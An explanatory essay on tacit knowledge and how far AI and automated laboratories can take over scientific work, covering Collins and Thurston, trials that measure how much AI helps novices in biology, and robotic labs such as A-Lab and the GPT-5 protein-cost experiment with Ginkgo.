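The claim that AI can learn only what people have recorded used to be almost true of all computers. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) explains that a programmer has to understand every step of a task before telling a computer to do it. That is easy for a payroll and very hard for tasks that people understand only tacitly, an obstacle that Autor, an economist, called Polanyi's paradox. His two examples of such tasks were organizing a closet, which is physical, and developing a hypothesis, which is theoretical.

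He saw two ways round it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a machine no longer needs the skill. Robots fit windscreens on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but in 2014 people still had to replace broken ones. Engineers can also use machine learning, in which a machine infers the rules from examples.

Image recognition was an early success. Nobody can write down rules that pick out every photograph of a cat, though any child can recognize a cat. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, had an error rate of about 15% in a leading competition, compared with 26% for the next-best entry.

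Strong players of the board game Go often defend a move by saying only that its shape looks right. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beat the 2016 version 100 games to none.

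So a machine can acquire knowledge that people can't put into words, sometimes without any record from people. AlphaGo Zero could do so because a computer can play a game quickly and the rules decide who won. A machine learning a laboratory skill gets far fewer tries. With Chekhov's method, pumping out the air for each test of a sapphire crystal took about 75 minutes, and measuring a good crystal took about 20 more. A robot that tried 500 different amounts of grease would need at least 33 days. That is slow but possible, and the robot would then have a number for something that the Glasgow physicists could only judge by eye.

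### What AI could learn from text, video and sensors

| Kind of tacit knowledge | From text | From video and sensors | Hardest part to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Yes, once somebody writes it down | Often, because a camera also records what nobody thought to mention | Which detail matters |
| Somatic | Little more than hints | Partly, if sensors record force and touch as well as pictures | The feel of the material |
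| Collective | A lot, where the community writes a lot | Some, from recorded talks and meetings | What experts say only in private |

A video of a working TEA laser would have shown the capacitor hanging upside down above the electrode, even if its owners thought this too trivial to mention. But it wouldn't have shown that the position mattered. Collins heard of a British group that built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser and gave up when it didn't work. An AI with videos of many working and failing lasers might do better by comparing them.

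Somatic knowledge is harder to get from a recording, since video can't show how a fuel capsule feels through a tool. Sensors in the tool could record the forces, although few laboratories have a reason to install them. But a machine may not need the human version of a skill. A robot could weigh the grease it applies instead of judging the amount by feel. Collins thinks that people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, and that doing so is hard for us largely because of the bodies we have.

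Collective knowledge is the kind that Collins thinks nobody can make explicit for the foreseeable future. His standard example is language, which he says an individual can only "borrow" because the whole community of speakers decides how it changes (quoted in the economics blog Knowledge Problem, 2010). Yet language models have learned to use language fluently, mostly from text. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that neural networks might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet.

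Collins and Thorne still think that models lack what they would need at the frontier of a science, where experts are still talking and have written little. Several of the physicists' reasons for ignoring the fringe paper look easy to automate, since a program can check how often an author is cited or whether a journal's contributors mainly cite each other. Collins and Thorne reply that filtering papers by such statistics would also exclude every radical new idea. Physicists do sometimes consider a strange claim, as they did when Joe Weber, a respected pioneer of the field, said that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone believed.

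This limit is real but may not last. Collins and Thorne concede that a model could learn from experts' conversations if it could listen to them, but they doubt that listening would be enough without the orderly training physicists get first. Collins has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists without that training, and he thinks the lack shows in his judgement.

Another of their claims has already failed. They argued that language models seem to get smarter mainly because they have more human writing to learn from, and that models could not yet do the original research a doctorate requires. But no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude and Alpöge found one. Proving a precise statement is a different ability, though, from judging which half-formed idea deserves attention.

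Collins and Thorne also describe some sciences as "hypernormal", meaning that researchers agree so fully on procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. They see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to research in such a science. Their example is molecular biology, which counts against the usual order of displacement because people do it at the bench.

### What publishing leaves out

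Even if a machine could learn laboratory skill, today's language models may lack the training data to do so. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientific publishing filters out more than the failed attempts that Erdil found missing from papers. A model trained on the literature never learns which reagents vary between suppliers, which published recipes work only with an unmentioned adjustment, or which ideas several groups have tried and quietly dropped. Training on more papers of the same sort won't help, because they leave out the same knowledge.

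One example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. Some published recipes for one promising family of ceramics reliably produce unwanted by-products that the instructions leave out. A sample can also appear to conduct ions well because of its shape rather than its material. An experienced researcher may notice that a result looks too clean without being able to explain why.

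Bisht and colleagues think a model can't learn when to give up on an idea from a record that contains mainly successes, and they offer some evidence that the missing failures matter. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a program on their laboratory's unpublished failed attempts to make crystals, and it then beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. Ding and Li (2025) found that language models doing simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis.

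They also argue that larger models won't close the gap, because more positive results can't teach what failed experiments would. In response to the objection that people are biased too, they say an AI should be compared with the whole community of scientists, who correct one another by repeating experiments and reviewing papers. They argue that asking several AIs doesn't provide that correction. When they asked 12 leading models for new hypotheses based on published papers, ideas from different companies' models were almost as alike as repeated answers from a single model.

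But the crystal experiment partly undermines the case made by Bisht and colleagues. The failed runs were unpublished, but they were recorded in the laboratory's old notebooks, and a program learned from them once somebody supplied them. A company with its own laboratory could record every failed run automatically. Much of what they call missing is therefore relational, and their own proposals reflect this. They want journals to accept negative results, experienced researchers to annotate videos of procedures, and AI developers to train systems in detailed simulations, where failure has few consequences.

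An agent can also fill a gap in its training by asking somebody, as a newcomer does. The American group that phoned the laser's designers needed answers about tolerances and materials, and an agent could ask such questions by email. So the argument is strongest for a model that works only from published papers, and weaker for one that has a laboratory's notebooks, a camera over the bench and colleagues to consult.

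Bisht and colleagues exclude mathematics from their argument. In effect, they accept that AI will displace theoretical work first, at least in mathematics, but their reason is that proof checkers are fast, not that mathematicians have written down everything they know.

### Tacit knowledge in mathematics

It is doubtful that theory depends much less on tacit knowledge than experiment does, because mathematicians have not written everything down either. In his first paper on the laser, Collins wrote that all types of knowledge, "however pure", rest partly on tacit rules. Anyone who can do algebra knows that x means the same thing in chalk as in ballpoint, that it keeps its value within a problem but not between problems, and that a capital X may mean something else. No teacher lists these rules, and a complete list would be endless. Collins studied experimenters because their tacit skills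 are easier to see than theorists'.

William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, described tacit knowledge in his own field in the 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he discovered that specialists relied on theorems that might have no written source and knew that some published theorems were false. Newcomers learned which theorems to trust by asking. He concluded that mathematical knowledge was "embedded in the minds and in the social fabric" of the people working on a topic, and that documents only supported it.

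Thurston also noticed how much mathematicians lose when they write their ideas down. One specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, using gestures, drawings and sound effects. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. Thurston lists seven ways to think of a derivative, including as the slope of a curve, as a speed, and as what a curve looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. He says the differences between them start to disappear in a formal definition.

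Thurston's own early subject shows what can happen when such knowledge isn't passed on. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems in the theory of foliations, a branch of geometry, and published the most important ones in the usual formal style. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field, though plenty of interesting questions remained. He thought they left partly because his papers assumed a background that few readers had, and partly because mathematicians want credit for theorems of their own. By the time of the essay, he thought few people understood the subject as well as its specialists once had, even though the papers were still available.

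Thurston had a stake in the matter, because he was replying to a paper that had used his work as an example of intuitive or speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that he never fully published the proof in question. His critics, Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, thought his analysis might fit other sciences better, because mathematics has much more effective ways of ensuring reliable results. Thurston himself thought that documents carried more of the knowledge in algebra than in geometry. Still, nothing in the essay or the replies suggests that mathematicians do without tacit knowledge. Theoretical physicists have tacit knowledge too, which would help to explain why GPT-6 Astra failed some FrontierPhysics projects for lack of physical intuition.

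Theorists and experimenters share two of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge, the relational and the collective. Only the third, somatic knowledge, belongs mainly to experimenters, so tacit knowledge as a whole doesn't separate theory from experiment.

Tacit knowledge did not protect mathematics either. AI proved famous theorems without first absorbing the unwritten culture that Thurston describes, because Lean accepts any valid proof, even if it looks strange to a specialist. That may be partly why Moshkovitz found the proof of her conjecture so hard to follow. Thurston had expected formal proof to help mathematicians, but in 1994 he called it "out of reach and mostly irrelevant".

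It is also easy to tell whether a laser works, which is partly why Collins chose to study it. But each attempt could be slow, since a group whose laser failed might spend weeks machining new parts. Tacit knowledge saves a skilled person most of those attempts, so it should best protect scientists from displacement where attempts are slow and expensive. A fast robot with a reliable measurement could erode that protection even in experimental work. Theorists' taste in problems might keep its value for longer, since no quick trial can test it.

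## Laboratory skill: how far AI help takes a beginner

If tacit knowledge protects laboratory work from AI, then AI should help a beginner much more with answering questions about an experiment than with doing it. Researchers have now measured both kinds of help. The result matters for scientists' jobs even before robots can do the physical work, because employers could replace some experts with cheaper beginners if AI could coach the beginners well enough.

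### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had spent no more than two weeks on this kind of laboratory work. A random draw put 76 of them in a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 in a group that could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (an LLM is a large language model).

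Participants could work in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and the staff taught them nothing about laboratory work except safety. They had to pick their materials from a stock list that also contained things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

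The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The researchers treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core tasks because together they represent the main steps in making a virus. The virus in the trial was harmless and couldn't reproduce by itself.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
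| Cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The trial's main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

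AI's clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. If AI made no difference, a lead at least this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That comparison is less reliable because people who were doing badly may have been more likely to stop coming. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

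So few people finished the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five in one statistical model. It estimates a ratio:

ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI makes no difference. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about a quarter, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely.

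The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step, except the last one in cloning. Leading on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. But the results suggest that AI helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish.

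### What the forecasters expected

The lack of a clear benefit surprised most specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a companion survey of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). According to Hong and colleagues, those surveyed had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks.

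Both groups fell well short of that, so the trial was too small to settle the question. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it with completion rates this low.

In cell culture, by contrast, far more people succeeded without AI than the researchers had expected. They had assumed it would be hard, since it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher. The assessors tested only whether enough cells survived, and an expert might have got better results with less waste. Still, this is evidence against the strongest form of the argument's third premise, because a motivated beginner can learn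 at least one basic bench skill from web pages and videos.

### The same kind of help at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had studied science and could program, mostly took one long coding problem each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The models were of the same generation as those Active Site used.

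AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four tests with expert scores, beginners with AI beat the experts. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the beginners had become better biologists.

AI multiplied beginners' odds of success on desk tasks by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the laboratory, AI helped most clearly with cell culture, where it multiplied the odds by about 1.8. The two studies used different people and different tasks, so the exact size of the gap means little, but a smaller effect in the laboratory is what the premise about tacit knowledge predicts.

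Poor use of AI held beginners back in both studies. In the desk-based study, the models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, for example 49% against 25% on one molecular biology test. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a model could have analyzed images of their cells or equipment. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The AI group's confidence in the models also fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

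The exception was one desk problem, where AI gave no advantage. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper beforehand, which left less for AI to find. This hints that much of AI's value to a beginner lies in finding the right information, but the evidence is weak because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The gap between desk and bench doesn't measure only hands-on skill, because some of the failures at the bench began on a computer. In the cloning task, participants first had to decide which pieces of DNA to join and how, which required no lab work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks to see what had happened. The analysis was a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute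 RAND.

Rodriguez and colleagues counted what each of the trial's 77 people with AI used in their last attempt. Only 33 had chosen the right pieces of DNA, and 29 of those had also chosen a method that could work. In the trial's original count, 60 people had requested materials and 56 of them had asked for the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so that count made lab work look like the obstacle. But many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

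Of the 29 people who reached the bench with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole AI group. If better advice had given all 77 people in that group a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, the total would have been about 32. The true number would probably be lower, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been the more careful workers.

The models' wrong answers were part of the problem, so the trial is weaker evidence that beginners fail for lack of tacit knowledge. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so the lab work was an obstacle too.

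Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit even if AI could teach no more about handling than before, but better plans would not help people whose problem was handling.

### Watching and showing

Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group rated each model separately and used AI more often than any one website, so the ratings don't show that videos helped more than all the models together. But Hong and colleagues think a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text can. That fits Collins's idea of somatic knowledge, the bodily skill that people can't fully put into words.

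An AI that could show people what to do and watch them work might then do better than one that only writes, but an early attempt at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was discouraging. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound. Volunteers found it distracting and went back to reading text. ChatGPT also struggled with the laboratory's equipment, and often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

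In the study, ten employees with no laboratory experience had to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could consult o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, through text, and five had only the internet. Three people in the AI group succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one in the internet group. With groups this small, the AI group would have a lead at least that large by chance about one time in four, even if AI made no difference. Experts stepped in when people in either group got stuck, and some people with AI complained that its long answers slowed them down.

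Newer systems give the AI a view of the bench. LabOS uses smart glasses that send what the wearer sees to an AI model every five to ten seconds. The model can guide the wearer through the next step or warn them about a lapse in sterile technique or a wrong chemical. This could address a weakness of the Active Site trial, in which beginners had to notice a problem and describe it before AI could help.

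Le Cong, who helped develop the AI-powered smart glasses, says novices wearing them got the same results as experts. "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor," Cong says in Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*. Because Cong is judging a system he helped develop, a randomised trial with outside assessors would be much stronger evidence. Kourosh Darvish, a robotics scientist at the University of Toronto who wasn't involved, calls the work promising but wants researchers to agree on standards for testing such systems.

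### Help for trained scientists

AI may help beginners less than anyone else at the bench, because they often can't tell when its advice is wrong or think of the right question to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why trained researchers have reported more success with AI. No trial comparable to Active Site's seems to have tested trained scientists at the bench, or beginners using 2026 models.

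The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to one of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), and four leading models came out while it was under way. Developers can run a written test on a new model before they release it, but the models in a laboratory trial are out of date by the time the results appear. The co-author wants such trials about twice a year, and expects those with experts to be harder still, because experts are more difficult to recruit and it is less clear what counts as success when the research is new.

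Until then, the best evidence about scientists is their own accounts. The 12 scientists Hou and colleagues interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* gave three main reasons for keeping AI out of their physical work, only one of which was tacit knowledge.

The most common concern was the damage a mistake could do. A neuroscientist described spending about six months training rats and three months building the tiny devices he implants in their brains, in operations that can take eight hours or more. One piece of bad advice could waste all of that work. A fusion scientist made a similar point about experiments that a team may get only ten chances to run.

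Other scientists couldn't use a computer where they worked. A fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks because they might contaminate its clean room. Wi-Fi signals can interfere with the electrodes that record a rat's brain activity. A biochemist who often has chemicals on her gloves works from a laminated sheet that she can spray clean.

These two barriers may not last as long as the third. Engineers could build a camera and a speaker into a clean room, and scientists may accept more advice from AI as it makes fewer mistakes. But scientists would first need to see AI work in their own laboratories, and one fusion scientist said that colleagues were much more comfortable trusting another person than AI with important data.

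AI helped some researchers with physical tasks in which they were beginners. A primate researcher doing fieldwork asked ChatGPT, by voice, which blade would cut acrylic. A psychologist used it to diagnose a graphics card fault that had nearly made her cancel a day of experiments. Mistakes in these tasks would have had minor consequences.

Asked to design an ideal assistant, the scientists mostly wanted one that would monitor equipment, organise the laboratory's knowledge, warn them when they were tired or do chores. They were less keen on one that would do the science for them. Most of them were early in their careers, and the group was probably more open to AI than scientists in general, so others might want even less from it.

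Companies have begun to test newer models on the judgement behind bench work, but not on the bench work itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks that start from raw experimental data. Earlier tests mostly used figures that scientists had selected for publication, which can leave out the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations common in everyday lab work.

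Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested the harder skill of deciding what to do next. They took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and gave each agent only what the laboratory knew at the time. Each agent had to commit to a next step, and the researchers scored that step on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents met between 18% and 30%.

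The 41% score doesn't mean that the agents would fail at most everyday decisions, because the researchers had reworked any task that a model passed too easily, and a choice that differed from the laboratory's might sometimes have been just as good. The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the score. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they already had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist could often supply such a hint, so the agents may be more useful to an expert than to a beginner.

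## Automated laboratories: how much bench work robots now do

Besides coaching a beginner, AI can bring its knowledge to the bench through software that chooses each experiment and robots that carry it out. Automated laboratories test the claim about robots in the argument's fourth premise, which is that neither robots nor data will soon remove the need for human hands. These laboratories already do a few kinds of bench work much faster than people can. How soon they will do the rest depends mostly on how much engineering each new experiment needs.

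### How the loop works

An automated laboratory repeats four steps.

1. **Design.** Software picks a batch of experiments, such as 78 different mixtures.
2. **Run.** Robots measure out the ingredients, combine them and heat or incubate them.
3. **Measure.** An instrument records a result for each mixture, such as how brightly it glows.
4. **Choose again.** The software uses the results to pick the next batch.

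Many laboratories automate only part of this loop. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a robot dispensing liquids from a script isn't adaptive if a person selects the experiments. A program can also select experiments adaptively while people still carry them out.

In the last step the software has to balance mixtures that look promising against mixtures it knows little about. One common rule gives each candidate a score:

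score = predicted result + k × uncertainty of the prediction

Suppose k is 1, and the software predicts that mixture A will yield 2.0 grams, give or take 0.1, and that mixture B will yield 1.8, give or take 0.5. A scores 2.1 and B scores 2.3, so the laboratory tests B, although A has the higher predicted yield. Some newer laboratories leave the choice to a language model, which can also use information from written sources.

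### From Adam to A-Lab

In 2009 Ross King's group reported that Adam, a robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales, had proposed which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and run experiments to test its proposals. King's next robot scientist, Eve, screened compounds as possible drugs and used the results to choose which to test next. Other groups built similar systems for growing carbon nanotubes and tuning quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow.

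The materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder runs A-Lab in Berkeley, the best-known automated materials laboratory. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes how the lab's robotic arms dispense and mix powders, load furnaces and carry the products to an X-ray machine. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares that pattern with the expected one. If a recipe fails, the system tries another.

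In 2023 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days. Critics including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton replied that it had made no new materials. They thought many of the X-ray patterns matched too poorly to identify a compound. They also objected that the computer predictions had assumed a regular arrangement of two kinds of metal atom. In many of the real samples the two metals were probably mixed at random, and chemists already knew those mixed versions.

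In a later *Author Correction* in Nature, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that their training data had included by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. This lowered A-Lab's success rate from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones.

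The robots did the handling fairly well. Most of the trouble was in interpreting the patterns and knowing what chemists had already made, which is desk work. AI may now be better at that part. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a large database of computed crystals and asked for an untried material for solar cells. The agent dropped its first candidate because the two metals would probably mix at random in the furnace, the same problem critics found in A-Lab's list. It reached a different candidate and a synthesis plan after 4 minutes and 20 seconds, but nobody has yet made the material to test the plan.

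### GPT-5 in charge of the mixtures

In February 2026 OpenAI announced an experiment it had run with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company with its own robotic laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* ("titer" means the amount of protein per litre), Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make protein by adding DNA and other ingredients to an extract of burst bacteria, instead of using living cells. The test protein was an engineered version of a jellyfish protein that glows green.

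Meagan Olsen, a doctoral student at Northwestern University who worked with the bioengineer Michael Jewett, set the record to beat. According to Nature's news story, *Will self-driving ‘robot labs’ replace biologists?* (2026), she tested 1,231 mixtures in more than 40 experiments over four months. Her recipe was at least six times cheaper than earlier ones.

GPT-5 designed six rounds of experiments. Each plate had 384 small wells and usually held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.

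| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started with no data and no example recipes |
| 2 | 32 | It had the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 got web access, a computer, fuller data and Olsen's paper; staff improved the cell extract and the DNA |
| 5 | 62 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | Staff used a checklist written by experts to select among GPT-5's designs |

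The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on these 480 plates in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the more familiar figure of over 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, which covers the whole project. By either count, the laboratory tested mixtures at least 16 times as fast as Olsen had.

The best mixture made protein at $422 a gram, compared with $698 for Olsen's, a cut of 40%. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. These two results are connected:

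cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein it makes

A litre of Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 and made 2.4 grams, or $698 a gram. The new mixture made 3.04 grams a litre at $422 a gram, so a litre must have cost about $1,283. About half of the 40% saving therefore came from the cheaper mixture and half from the higher yield.

Neither half is entirely due to GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture, and Ginkgo's robots added fixed amounts of both to every well, with a sixth less extract and about two-fifths less DNA than Olsen had used. Those reductions explain roughly four-fifths of the saving per litre, though GPT-5 still had to find other ingredients that kept the yield high with less extract. The biggest improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 got its new tools and Olsen's paper just as the staff improved the extract and the DNA,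 so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

In Buntz (2026), *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty says that people chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments, and the automated laboratory carried them out. People also prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the programs that controlled the robots. The headline numbers, including the $422 figure, come from tests in which staff repeated the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the robots' plates do.

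In plates, the cheapest mixture made about 0.29 grams per litre, little more than the estimated 0.25 for Olsen's recipe. Another of GPT-5's mixtures made 0.72 grams per litre in plates, though the replicates varied a lot. In tubes, it cost only slightly more per gram than the cheapest mixture.

According to Buntz, Jewett told Nature that the winning recipe was "broadly similar" to his laboratory's and that it was hard to know how much the published work had helped GPT-5. There is some evidence that the model could have got part of the way alone. Before it saw Olsen's paper, it had suggested replacing one expensive group of ingredients with cheaper precursors, a change central to her recipe. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had basic design mistakes, one of them a unit conversion error that left every well with nothing but two sugars.

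Olsen's search looks more efficient per experiment. She cut the cost of the ingredients other than extract and DNA at least sixfold with 1,231 mixtures, while GPT-5 cut it by a further factor of 2.3 with about 24 times as many. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, since later improvements to a recipe are usually harder to find. Olsen's recipe has also worked in a wider range of tests. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, the paper that introduced it, found that it worked in different places, with different batches of extract and for different proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of GPT-5's recipes on 12 other proteins and got easily visible amounts of six.

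### Why this task suited robots

Almost every physical step was a transfer of liquid between standard plates, which laboratory robots have done for decades. The robots could run many plates at once, so the reaction time of about 20 hours delayed them much less than if they had tested one mixture at a time. A bad mixture wasted only 20 microlitres.

The result was also easy to measure. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, says that designing an optimal experiment is usually hard to do and hard to check. The team chose the green protein because its glow gives a fast, clear signal, which is close to the checkable answers that have helped AI in mathematics.

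Even so, the robots needed people with bench experience. In the first round, supposedly identical wells on some plates differed by more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 spotted the problem in the data and noted it in its notebook, but Ginkgo's staff had to test the liquids by hand to find the cause. Some were too concentrated to dispense accurately, and others were forming solid particles. After the staff changed these liquids, the typical variation fell to 17%.

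### Newer laboratories

Ceder's group has since built a version of A-Lab inside a sealed glovebox, so that its robots can work with materials that air would ruin. The group used AI agents to search for solid lithium compounds that could replace the liquid in batteries. The laboratory made 352 samples, covering 72% of the 171 possible pairs of 19 metals. Only one of the first 75 samples the agents proposed both conducted well and was pure enough, compared with four of the last 75. The agents may have been learning, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

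Other laboratories now run similar loops. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a laboratory that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. Gaulin's *Closed-Loop Autonomous Materials Discovery System Advances Lab Innovation* describes MARS, a system in Shenzhen that links several language-model agents to robots that make and test materials.

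In biology, companies have started selling robotic bench work. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo opened its robotic laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, with runs starting at $39. The US Department of Energy is paying Ginkgo to build a laboratory with 97 robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, due to open by 2030. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site* that the drug company Novo is buying an autonomous laboratory from Ginkgo for its research site in Waltham, Massachusetts.

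Automated laboratories still do only a small part of experimental science. Ginkgo, which has a strong interest in promoting automation, says in *What is an autonomous lab?* that people did the "overwhelming majority" of experimental work by hand in 2025. In materials science, *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) concludes that automated tools have not considerably changed the overall rate at which scientists discover and make new materials.

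### Robots that can use a laboratory built for people

The machines at Ginkgo and Berkeley each do a fixed job with standard containers. A general-purpose laboratory robot would have arms and cameras and use the same glassware and instruments as a person, so a laboratory could automate a new experiment without new equipment.

Bench work is hard for robots that learn from data. The reasons listed in *Pipette* (2026) include transparent containers, small targets, cramped spaces and the cost of collecting real data. Most robot models were also trained on household objects or tabletop tasks, so *LabVLA* (2026) generates practice runs in simulated laboratories. *DexBioLab* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated biology laboratory with 14 tasks for robots, some with visible flames, vapour or bubbles. The robots' performance varied widely between tasks.

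*Labference* (2026) distinguishes a robot's ability to choose the right action from its ability to carry it out. In one task, which appears to take place in simulation, a robot has to place weights on a scale until it reads a target. If the target is 200 grams and the scale reads 150, the robot should add 50, and try again if it drops the weight beside the pan. Models that turn camera images directly into movements often managed to move a weight but sometimes picked the wrong one. A system controlled by a GPT model picked the right weight in all ten trials but finished only eight, partly because it dropped things. It also spent too long reasoning to be practical.

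Robots in most automated laboratories follow a fixed sequence of movements and can't detect or correct mistakes as they go, such as dropping a weight, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026). The paper describes a camera-based add-on intended to fix this.

The most ambitious attempt so far to make automated laboratories flexible is *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), in which GPT-6 Astra extended laboratories in Toronto and Amsterdam to tasks that nobody had set them up for. The researcher supplies a goal, photographs of the room and a way to communicate with each machine. The AI builds a simulated copy of the laboratory, practises there, and then refines the movements on the real robots using cameras and force sensors.

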